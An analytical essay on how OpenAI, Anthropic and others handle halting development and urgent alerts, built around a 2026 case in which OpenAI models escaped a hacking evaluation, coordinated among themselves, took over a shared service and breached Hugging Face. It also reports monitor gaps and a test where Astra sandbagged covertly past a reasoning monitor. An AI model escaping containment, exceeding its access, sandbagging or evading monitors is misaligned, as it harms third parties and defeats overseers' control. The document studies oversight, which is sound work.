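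Access to the facts doesn't guarantee good judgment either. No one had better information than OpenAI about the model that breached Hugging Face. Yet Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The case for executive control is much stronger for decisions to proceed than for decisions to pause. A mistaken pause wastes time and money, but an executive can reverse it the next morning, while a mistaken release may do irreversible harm. A company could therefore let a senior evaluator hold a release for a few days while the chief executive keeps the decision to proceed. Some evaluators would use this power too often, but the company would see who they were and could limit how many times each person may use it.

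A real veto for the board would be harder to arrange, because directors work part-time and rely on the executives for information. It is possible, though, because Anthropic already requires its board and trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk that competitors pose regardless of what Anthropic does. Under a less demanding rule, the company would give directors two working days' notice and any dissent from the evaluators before releasing a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, so two more days would have made little difference to the launch.

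## Halting development or holding back a release

A company that doubts its safeguards can hold back a model's release or stop developing it. Holding back the release does not reduce the risk inside the company, where staff may still be training the model, testing it and using it to write code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an explicit instruction to stop development, and in August 2026 the company had to decide for the first time how to apply it.

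### OpenAI's halt clause

When a model reaches Critical in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI instructs staff to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The required action is clear, and the default is strong because work stays stopped if nobody specifies them.

But the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which is much easier than building them. A separate rule closes this loophole by requiring that a Critical model have safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Staff therefore have to specify the safeguards and then implement them before they continue development.

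OpenAI did not expect to need the clause soon. In April 2025 it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The update would presumably have contained the standard for Critical models, because the 2025 appendix gives example safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had not published an update when Astra's results came in.

An engineer with an Astra training run in progress would have had trouble applying the clause. "Development" could mean only the training that changes a model, or it could include evaluations, internal coding work and safety research. Stopping everything would also stop the tests that show how dangerous the model is. The clause applies to a model that reaches Critical, and OpenAI does not say whether it also applies when staff are unsure if a model has reached that level, although it does require extra safeguards for models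 it forecasts will reach it. The clause has no deadline for stopping and does not specify who gives the order. Most of the Safety Advisory Group's listed duties concern deployments rather than training runs, which leaves the decision to the chief executive or a designee, who makes "all final decisions".

The framework also allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards pass the same loosely worded test as a High model's. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* took Critical to mean that a company should not train the model further and should ideally return to an earlier saved copy, or delete the model if necessary, but OpenAI has no such instruction.

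### Anthropic and Google on stopping

An earlier edition of METR's comparison found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic loosened its condition, along with other commitments, in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

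In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development. This is compatible with its argument against pausing alone, which doesn't apply if everyone pauses. But version 3.4 of its policy gives staff less to rely on than version 2.2 did. Under version 2.2, a researcher who found that a dangerous model lacked adequate safeguards could point to a company-wide promise not to train it. Under version 3.4, the researcher would have to persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving development decisions.

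At Google, a decision to stop training would presumably be part of the response plan that follows an alert. Google can hold back a general release more directly, by not approving the safety case. But a rule about release would not require anyone to stop a training run, even if a tester got an alarming result halfway through.

### OpenAI's actions, July to September 2026

OpenAI had begun halting work before it knew how capable Astra was. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously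 slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The next day it announced this conclusion and stricter security for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

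By 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Some Astra training and evaluations had met the new requirements and were going ahead, but a "significant number" of workloads remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Forlini said other research and work on customer products continued.

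OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the night it first could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

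### The evidence for Critical

Between the first announcement and the release, OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could attack widely used, hardened software without help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

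Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run its own code on the machine. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

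Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical was reasonable. A model needs to meet only one of the two definitions of Critical, and OpenAI's own successes were against official or hardened versions of a browser and an operating system. A sceptical reviewer could have argued that these two are not the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's threshold, and cited Irregular's failures. The designation also burdened the company, since a narrower reading would have kept Astra at High and the halt clause would not have applied.

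### The reasons for the two-week pause

The halt clause probably didn't cause the two-week pause in training, the best-known part of the case. OpenAI wrote in September that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its training infrastructure, but it did not give exact dates. If the pause began soon after a breach in July, it began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August.

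OpenAI has given other reasons. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Altman also said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

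All of these may have contributed, but only the finding about Astra's cyber ability matches the halt clause, which depends on what a model can do. The Preparedness Framework has no instruction to pause training after a security breach or when a model shows signs of misalignment. At most, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. An employee who thought in July that training should stop would have had a good case, but not one based on the framework.

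### Whether the partial pause was enough

Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would "slow down development on Astra" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework's instruction at the Critical level is to halt development, though Forlini described it as a commitment to "pausing model development". OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and let the rest continue under stricter controls.

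This fits the framework on one reading. On 7 August, OpenAI had failed to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but it did not find that Astra had reached it until 1 September. By then it had new requirements in place, so the clause no longer called for a halt. On this reading, OpenAI did more in August than the framework required.

The other reading is more natural. OpenAI had treated doubt as enough at the High threshold since July 2025, and it would be strange to require firmer evidence at the more dangerous level. On this reading, the clause would have applied from the night of 6 August, and all further development of Astra should have stopped until a Critical standard existed.

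OpenAI's best reply is that it had a standard by the next day. It referred to its "strengthened security control requirements" and paused whatever failed to meet them. But the clause calls for safeguards as well as security controls, and the list of 7 August was mainly about security. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still gathering evidence of alignment before it would proceed with its largest run. If the standard was incomplete on 7 August, OpenAI fell short of the instruction by letting some Astra training continue.

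OpenAI was sensible to sort the work by risk, because a complete halt would also have stopped the evaluations and safety research. A better clause would require staff to stop all training that makes the model more capable, but allow tests in isolated environments. The engineer on duty could then have acted that night without waiting for someone to decide what "development" meant.

OpenAI had to devise most of the details of its response in August:

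| OpenAI's step | What the framework provided | What OpenAI had to devise |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on doubt about Astra | Extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical | The decision that doubt was enough to pause work |
| Pausing Astra work with weaker security | A halt until a Critical standard exists | The new requirements, and a way to sort work by whether it met them |
| Monitoring all of Astra's tool use | Monitoring as an example of a safeguard for High models | Coverage of every such use, and rules for responding to alerts |
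| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | No rule for pausing after a breach | The whole step |
| Holding back the largest run | The halt clause, if it extends to a model's successors | The evidence needed to restart |
| Limiting access to cyber abilities at release | Vetting users as an example of a safeguard for High models | Who would get access, and in what order |

The framework still gave OpenAI a name for the danger, and it made continuing as normal hard to defend once the company had announced that Astra might be Critical. But staff could not have used it to work out which runs to stop.

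### Restarting the work

OpenAI has not published a single document setting out its Critical standard, though it may have one internally, but its public descriptions give a fair idea of what the standard contains. In September, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must prevent attackers from misusing it and contain harmful actions by the model itself, both during development and after release. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and introduced alignment tests that new Astra models must pass before staff can use them. Each model that passes then goes through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available as a coding agent.

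These measures are specific enough for staff to follow, and an auditor could check most of them. The conditions for restarting the largest training run are much less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but did not say what result would have kept the run on hold.

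Some of its evidence was encouraging. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in which attacking the surrounding infrastructure was a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

Other results should have worried whoever approved the restart, if they had seen them by then. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. In one test OpenAI described, staff told models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading only the reasoning had caught nearly all such cases with Sol but caught fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly,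 "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, although the Institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could do so in practice.

Astra hid its reasoning in that test because OpenAI told it to. When it attacked the decoy infrastructure on instruction, a monitor that could also see its actions caught it every time. These results weaken the case for letting work resume on the basis of monitoring, though they don't show that Astra would deceive the company without being told to.

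The restarted run was also for future versions of Astra. Astra's good behaviour is evidence of how the model behaves at the start of such a run, but further training could change it. This is a reason to set the conditions for continuing in advance and to test the model at fixed points during the run. OpenAI may have done this, but it has not published any such conditions.

Now that OpenAI has Critical safeguards for cybersecurity, the halt clause will rarely apply in that category. Later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra still need sufficient safeguards, but no one has to stop work while the company writes a standard. The clause still applies in biology and self-improvement. OpenAI judged that Astra was not Critical in biology after the model scored below the cut-off on all four current tests for that threshold. To prepare for a model that is Critical in biology, the company held a two-day workshop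 with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders and is developing four scenarios to guide its choice of safeguards. If it finishes the biology standard before such a model arrives, staff may avoid a halt, as OpenAI had originally planned for every category.

### Releasing Astra with limits

OpenAI released Astra to the public while keeping some of its own experiments on hold. A research environment can be more dangerous than the released product, because customers use the model through filters and monitors that researchers often switch off to measure its full ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

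The public version of Astra refuses most requests for advanced hacking. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to more of its abilities, and planned to extend this to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. But the Daybreak Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, many of which fall outside the programme's purpose.

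OpenAI also put more work into testing the safeguards. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and OpenAI introduced fixes for them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, a better result than for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which testers found six universal jailbreaks.

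OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use has gaps. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's developer interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI disclosed these limits but did not say how much risk they leave, so a reader cannot tell how close the decision was.

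The restrictions hinder defenders, who need many of the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Limiting access is still a sensible response to a model like this, because the company can widen access later. The framework also gave staff more help with this than with any other part of the Astra case, since its examples include vetting users and widening access in stages.

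### Who made the decisions

Astra's system card is more specific than the 1 September post about who judged the safeguards sufficient. According to OpenAI, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. This matches the procedure in the Preparedness Framework and suggests that the group supported the release.

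OpenAI has not given a similar account of the decisions to stop and restart work. Its August posts do not say who reached the conclusion about Astra on 6 August, ordered the pauses or chose which workloads could continue. The September post does not say who approved restarting the large run. The leadership may have made all of these decisions with the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but the framework describes that procedure for deployments, and OpenAI has not confirmed using it for training.

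A release usually comes with a system card, so someone has to write down the reasons for it. No one has to do this when a company restarts a training run, although OpenAI now regards training as a source of serious risk. A short public note on each restart, stating which role was responsible and what the evidence was, would make these decisions as easy to check as release decisions.

### How outsiders judged the pause

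Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. As Axios reported, she argued that pacing AI development means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that measure, the length of the two-week pause matters less than whether OpenAI had met its standards when it resumed.

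Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause. But he expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. The difficulty of verification is the more serious problem for the framework, because a company that cannot measure alignment well has no obvious point at which to end a pause, and commercial pressure may determine when the pause ends.

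Forlini pointed out that by mid-August OpenAI had not published a full technical account of the breach, which made it hard to judge whether the new protocols were adequate. OpenAI had paused alone but evidently did not want to keep doing so. Forlini reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools for companies and countries to coordinate this kind of pacing.

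### Anthropic's position and Claude Mythos Preview

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI reported its training pause, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require one if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. According to Axios, it argued that its protections prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause.

That could be true, since a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop. But the argument depends on the safeguards working, and Anthropic's own models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. To apply the argument, Anthropic's staff would need to know which failure would mean the safeguards were no longer adequate and work should stop.

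Anthropic had already held back a model that year, restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. At the launch, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Axios' account does not tie the decision to any clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

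With Astra, OpenAI named the threshold and published evidence that the model had crossed it, so outsiders could question the finding or ask whether the limits on access matched the danger. Penn's explanation includes no comparable threshold. A manager preparing Anthropic's next model could take the explanation as a reason for caution, but would still need to know which test results should lead to restricted access and what would justify lifting the restrictions.

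## Responding to an urgent alert

OpenAI spent almost four weeks deciding how to handle Astra, and its staff could run more tests whenever the evidence was unclear. An on-call engineer who gets an alert about a model at night may have only minutes to respond. If the model is attacking a computer system, the attack can continue while the engineer looks for someone with the authority to stop it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in earlier versions of their frameworks to rehearse emergencies, but the current versions no longer include those promises. OpenAI's most specific instruction for an on-call engineer is the 30-minute rule of August 2026, which it introduced after its models broke into another company's systems.

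### OpenAI's fast track and safety drills

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, already had the fast track for urgent reports to the Safety Advisory Group. It also tasked the group with calling for safety drills and recommended at least one a year.

OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory". Staff would practise foreseeable emergencies, agree on default responses, and find out whether they would still follow them under pressure from the business and the company's own culture. It made sense to test this, because an engineer who knows that a run should stop may still hesitate to stop it when many colleagues depend on it.

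In OpenAI's worked example of the fast track, the Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting models and forecasts that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for the fast track, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the evidence, and training stops until safeguards are in place. A committee can handle an emergency with six months' warning, but OpenAI gave no example of a model that was already doing harm.

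In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz suggested requiring four groups to approve a risky deployment and giving each a "big red button" to halt things instantly in an emergency, until people had time to consider the matter properly. OpenAI did not add this emergency power to its framework.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept the fast track but replaced "the Preparedness team can request" with "we can request", so staff can no longer tell from the text who may ask for it. OpenAI also dropped the commitment to drills, explaining in the change log under "Deprioritize safety drills" that it was turning to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards. Red-teaming is a poor substitute for drills because it tests whether an attacker can beat a safeguard, not whether employees know what to do afterwards.

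Besides the requirement for round-the-clock security staff, the 2025 text has one passage relevant to alerts. OpenAI gives examples there of evidence that human oversight of a misaligned model works, including studies showing that people with the right expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". Such a study would resemble a drill, but OpenAI lists it only as something staff might do.

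### Anthropic's incident procedures

Anthropic made a broader promise under the heading "Readiness" in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would develop internal procedures for pausing training when a model reached a capability threshold, responding to security incidents involving model weights, and responding to severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in released models. The response to jailbreaks or vulnerabilities could include restricting access to a model in an emergency that staff could not otherwise control. Anthropic also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready.

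Version 2.2 also listed some concrete actions for when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not yet provide. Staff could block some of the model's answers, move users to a less capable model for certain subjects, or make automated monitoring more sensitive. If these measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, for a security problem, delete its weights. An engineer could carry out any of these actions. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the interim measures, so the list would have helped at night only if someone could reach both of them or they had delegated the decision.

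Version 3.4 contains neither the readiness promise nor the list of interim measures. Anthropic's governance section now has eight items, on subjects such as briefing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, reporting noncompliance and commissioning an annual outside review. None deals with incidents or exercises. The change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for a summary.

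Anthropic may still have and practise the procedures. It addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so Anthropic's document for that law may describe them. The change still matters to staff who use the Responsible Scaling Policy as their guide, because they can no longer learn from it that incident procedures exist.

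For models that reach its automated research threshold, Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This should produce more alerts, but the policy has no instructions on who must answer them or how quickly.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

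OpenAI has a separate plan for emergencies, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it has not published but summarises in the Frontier Governance Framework. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff follow the plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate the cause, scope and impact, and act to contain the incident if necessary. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and may review what it has learned.

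This is a sensible order of work, and it makes clear that an employee's concern can start the process without an automated alert. But the summary leaves out most of what an engineer would need during an incident:

- the severity levels and how to tell them apart;
- how quickly anyone must respond;
- the roles in charge, and who stands in for them;
- who may stop a model or a training run;
- what to do while the severity is still unclear.

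The full plan probably covers at least some of these, since OpenAI describes its definitions as "optimized for operational decision-making".

OpenAI also has a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. If a model hacks its way out of a test, that is both a safety incident and a security incident, and the summary does not state which plan comes first. If the two plans assign the incident to different teams, each team could assume the other is dealing with it. After July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem, writing that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

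### How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives enough dates to follow the response, which began well before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
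| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions |
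| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and investigators found a likely link to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation, informed Hugging Face and restricted network access |
| 23–29 July | Staff found another copy of a model from the same family still running | Shut down the family of models, including the last copy on 29 July |

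The decision on 27 June is the closest publicly recorded example of the on-call engineer's problem. The tool worked, and responders investigated and correctly identified the source. They also saw that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages, but they let the evaluation continue.

A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so scanning a network could have looked to the on-call staff like part of the exercise, which makes their advice easier to understand. OpenAI has not said publicly why they gave that advice, whom they consulted, or what instructions they had.

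Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, because other agents were active and the later escape used a different flaw. But it would have given staff a reason to look more closely. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before, and OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, when the service broke down. The breach of Hugging Face began six days later.

Leaders also lacked information that their colleagues had. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages, and the on-call responders saw it again a month later. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the messages and their significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders therefore had to judge whether it was safe to resume without this information.

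Restarting the hacking evaluations may have been the more damaging decision. OpenAI resumed them on 7 July, two days after finding the compromise, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC that night. The company had blocked the known weaknesses but had not dealt with agents that kept looking for new ones. An emergency rule needs to cover both who may stop the work and who may restart it.

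Once OpenAI understood the second alert, on 19 July, it moved quickly. By the next day it had stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face, and a day later it told the public. But this was nine days after the breach began, and Hugging Face had already discovered and announced it. OpenAI did not find and shut down the last copy of the models involved until 29 July. This suggests that it had no complete list of where they were running, which would make an instruction to stop a model hard to carry out.

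### What the monitoring had missed

Ordinary security tools raised the alerts on 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but Constantin reported that they were not running on the escaped model.

OpenAI's two accounts of the gap do not quite match. On 18 August, it wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Eight days later, it wrote in the technical report that the monitoring had concentrated on internal coding use "rather than research workloads", although a frontier training run is a research workload. By both accounts, the monitoring left out some of the settings in which a model could do damage.

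OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, and a day would have been ample time to stop the evaluation. But OpenAI had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, and its staff had decided to continue. The page would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to that alert.

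Outsiders have not examined that part of the response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page review therefore excludes the on-call advice of 27 June, the discovery on 5 July and the final response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI is still reviewing its processes, according to the company, and conceded in its own report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

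### The 30-minute rule

Under the rule it published on 18 August, OpenAI now expects paged teams to pause an activity if its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can show in time that the alert is false.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Since 7 August, it has also required the monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. The rule would have covered the July evaluations, because both models involved were at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

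The rule answers more of the six questions than the emergency provisions in the Preparedness Framework do:

| Question | OpenAI's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger observable? | Yes, the teams receive a page | A published list of critical boundaries |
| Is the measurement defined? | Partly: staff must "conclusively determine" that the alert is false | Whether a real event that staff expected counts as false |
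| Who decides, and who stands in? | The safety, security and research teams | A lead, and a rule for disagreements |
| What is the action? | Pause the activity | Whether to pause one agent, one run or all related runs |
| What is the deadline? | 30 minutes, presumably from the page | A stated starting point |
| What happens by default? | The teams pause the activity | A published backstop if nobody answers |

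The strongest part is the new default, under which staff would need a good reason to let an evaluation continue after an alert. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new default makes the vagueness elsewhere less dangerous, since a team that cannot agree on what an alert means should pause.

The rule could still fail because "false" can be read in two ways. The scanning on 27 June was real, so in one sense the alert was correct and staff should have paused. But someone could argue that an alert is false if the activity is a normal part of a hacking test, and on that reading staff could have cleared this alert within half an hour. OpenAI could prevent this by counting an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or stayed within limits that staff had written down before the test.

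The rule might not have applied in the first place, because it covers only the highest-priority alerts and the monitoring system might have given network scanning inside the research environment a lower priority. OpenAI is developing severity levels that will cover attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If either is rated severe enough, signs like those staff saw in May and June should trigger the rule in future.

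Responders also need clearer instructions about which runs to pause. In July, agents in separate evaluations passed information to one another, so if a single run had been paused, others could still have used what it had found. An engineer who has just been woken up should not have to work out which runs are connected. In August, OpenAI was building tools to halt evaluations by the type of work, agent or task, which would let responders stop a whole group at once.

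### An alert at three in the morning

Suppose OpenAI's monitoring system detects suspicious activity in an Astra evaluation at 3:00. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, so the alert could arrive as late as 3:30. The three teams then have until 4:00 to show that it is false.

At 3:40, a security engineer finds that an agent has contacted a machine outside the test. A researcher thinks the test's designers may have allowed this, but the person who would know is asleep. At 4:00 they still have no answer, so the engineer orders a pause. By then the agent has had an hour to act since the monitor detected the activity, and longer since the activity began.

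The teams don't have to use all of that time. If the page arrives at 3:05 and the engineer concludes at 3:15 that the alert is genuine, the engineer can order the pause then, 45 minutes sooner. The 30 minutes limit how long the teams may remain uncertain, and OpenAI should make sure responders don't treat them as a waiting period.

An hour's delay can be too long once an attack has succeeded. On 11 July, agents shared credentials for Hugging Face's production systems 26 minutes after first obtaining internal data from them. OpenAI estimates that a page could have come a full day before the breach, in which case an hour's delay would still have left 23 hours. The rule therefore depends on monitors that detect the first attempts to leave a test.

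Stopping the agent also depends on someone answering the alert. If everyone on call sleeps through the page, the deadline passes and the agent keeps working. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short time. This would be especially useful for hacking evaluations, because stopping one halfway through usually does little harm.

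### What false alarms would cost

Suppose the monitors send ten false top-priority alerts a week about one large training run. The teams clear seven in time to avoid a pause, and the other three each pause the run for two hours. The run loses six of the week's 168 hours, or about 3.6%. This would irritate the researchers, but the loss is small compared with the computing power the monitoring itself uses.

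The effect on responders could be worse. If a real violation occurs once every ten weeks, they will see about 100 false alarms for each real one. They will come to expect false alarms and may spend the 30 minutes looking for reasons to clear the alert. Suspicious activity is normal in hacking evaluations, so the tests that most need careful attention are likely to produce many of the false alarms.

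OpenAI could reduce the number of alerts by making the monitors less sensitive, but would then miss more real violations. A better remedy would be to have staff record why they cleared each alert and let someone outside the research team check a sample. The check would show whether staff were still applying the "conclusively" standard after several months, and which tests set off needless alerts, so that their designers could fix them.

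Needless pauses should also be weighed against the consequences of a missed attack. After July, OpenAI rebuilt part of its infrastructure, shut down a family of models and paused some training for two weeks. Ending one evaluation on 27 June would have been far less disruptive, even if the alert had turned out to be harmless.

### Whether responders have the authority to stop a run

OpenAI writes that the teams "are expected to pause", which is weaker than "must" and leaves room for a manager to ask for another half-hour. But OpenAI also writes in its technical report that responders to the most severe alerts "have the option to end the relevant experiments". Together, these statements mean that responders may stop an experiment as soon as they receive the page and should pause it once the 30 minutes are up.

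The Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive or a designee responsibility for "all final decisions", so an engineer who knew only that document could reasonably conclude that a costly pause needed approval from above. Nobody should read the framework that way in an emergency, but an engineer worried about annoying senior colleagues might do so.

OpenAI had not finished assigning responsibility when it introduced the rule. In the technical report, it said it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI lists this under "Changes made", although it describes most of the work in the future tense. It was reasonable for OpenAI to tell staff to pause before it had settled every other question, since they can discuss who is in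 charge once the model has stopped.

OpenAI could make the authority more secure by stating that any one of the three teams may order a pause without approval, and that nobody will be penalized for ordering one in good faith. That would have helped a responder who was unsure on 27 June. OpenAI could also require someone outside the team that owns the experiment to approve the restart, which would have added another reviewer to the decision of 7 July.

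Drills would also help, but none of the protocol's four planned parts is a drill. An engineer who had paused a large run in a drill, and seen that nobody objected, would find it easier to pause one in a real alert at four in the morning. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its drills in 2023.

### A rule outside the framework

OpenAI has said it will change the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together. For now, staff who open it during an incident will find the fast track but no mention of the 30 minutes.

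Keeping the rule elsewhere does let OpenAI adjust it along with the monitors. The company has already widened the monitoring. Its system card for Astra lists "universal monitoring" of the model's full activity, including its reasoning, among its internal protections.

However, a rule in a blog post has no clear status. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has not said who must approve a change to the 30-minute rule. OpenAI could extend the limit to two hours without revising any framework. An outsider reading the August post in December cannot tell whether the rule is still in force.

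The details would be better placed in the incident response plan, and the new protocol may put them there. But because OpenAI does not publish that plan, the framework should still include a short public commitment that staff who receive a top-priority alert may pause the activity on their own authority, and must do so if they cannot clear it within a stated time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company's safeguards must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by such models. A time limit in the framework would define "rapidly" in a way that an auditor could check.

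### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Engineers at other companies face the same problem. Axios reported that Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

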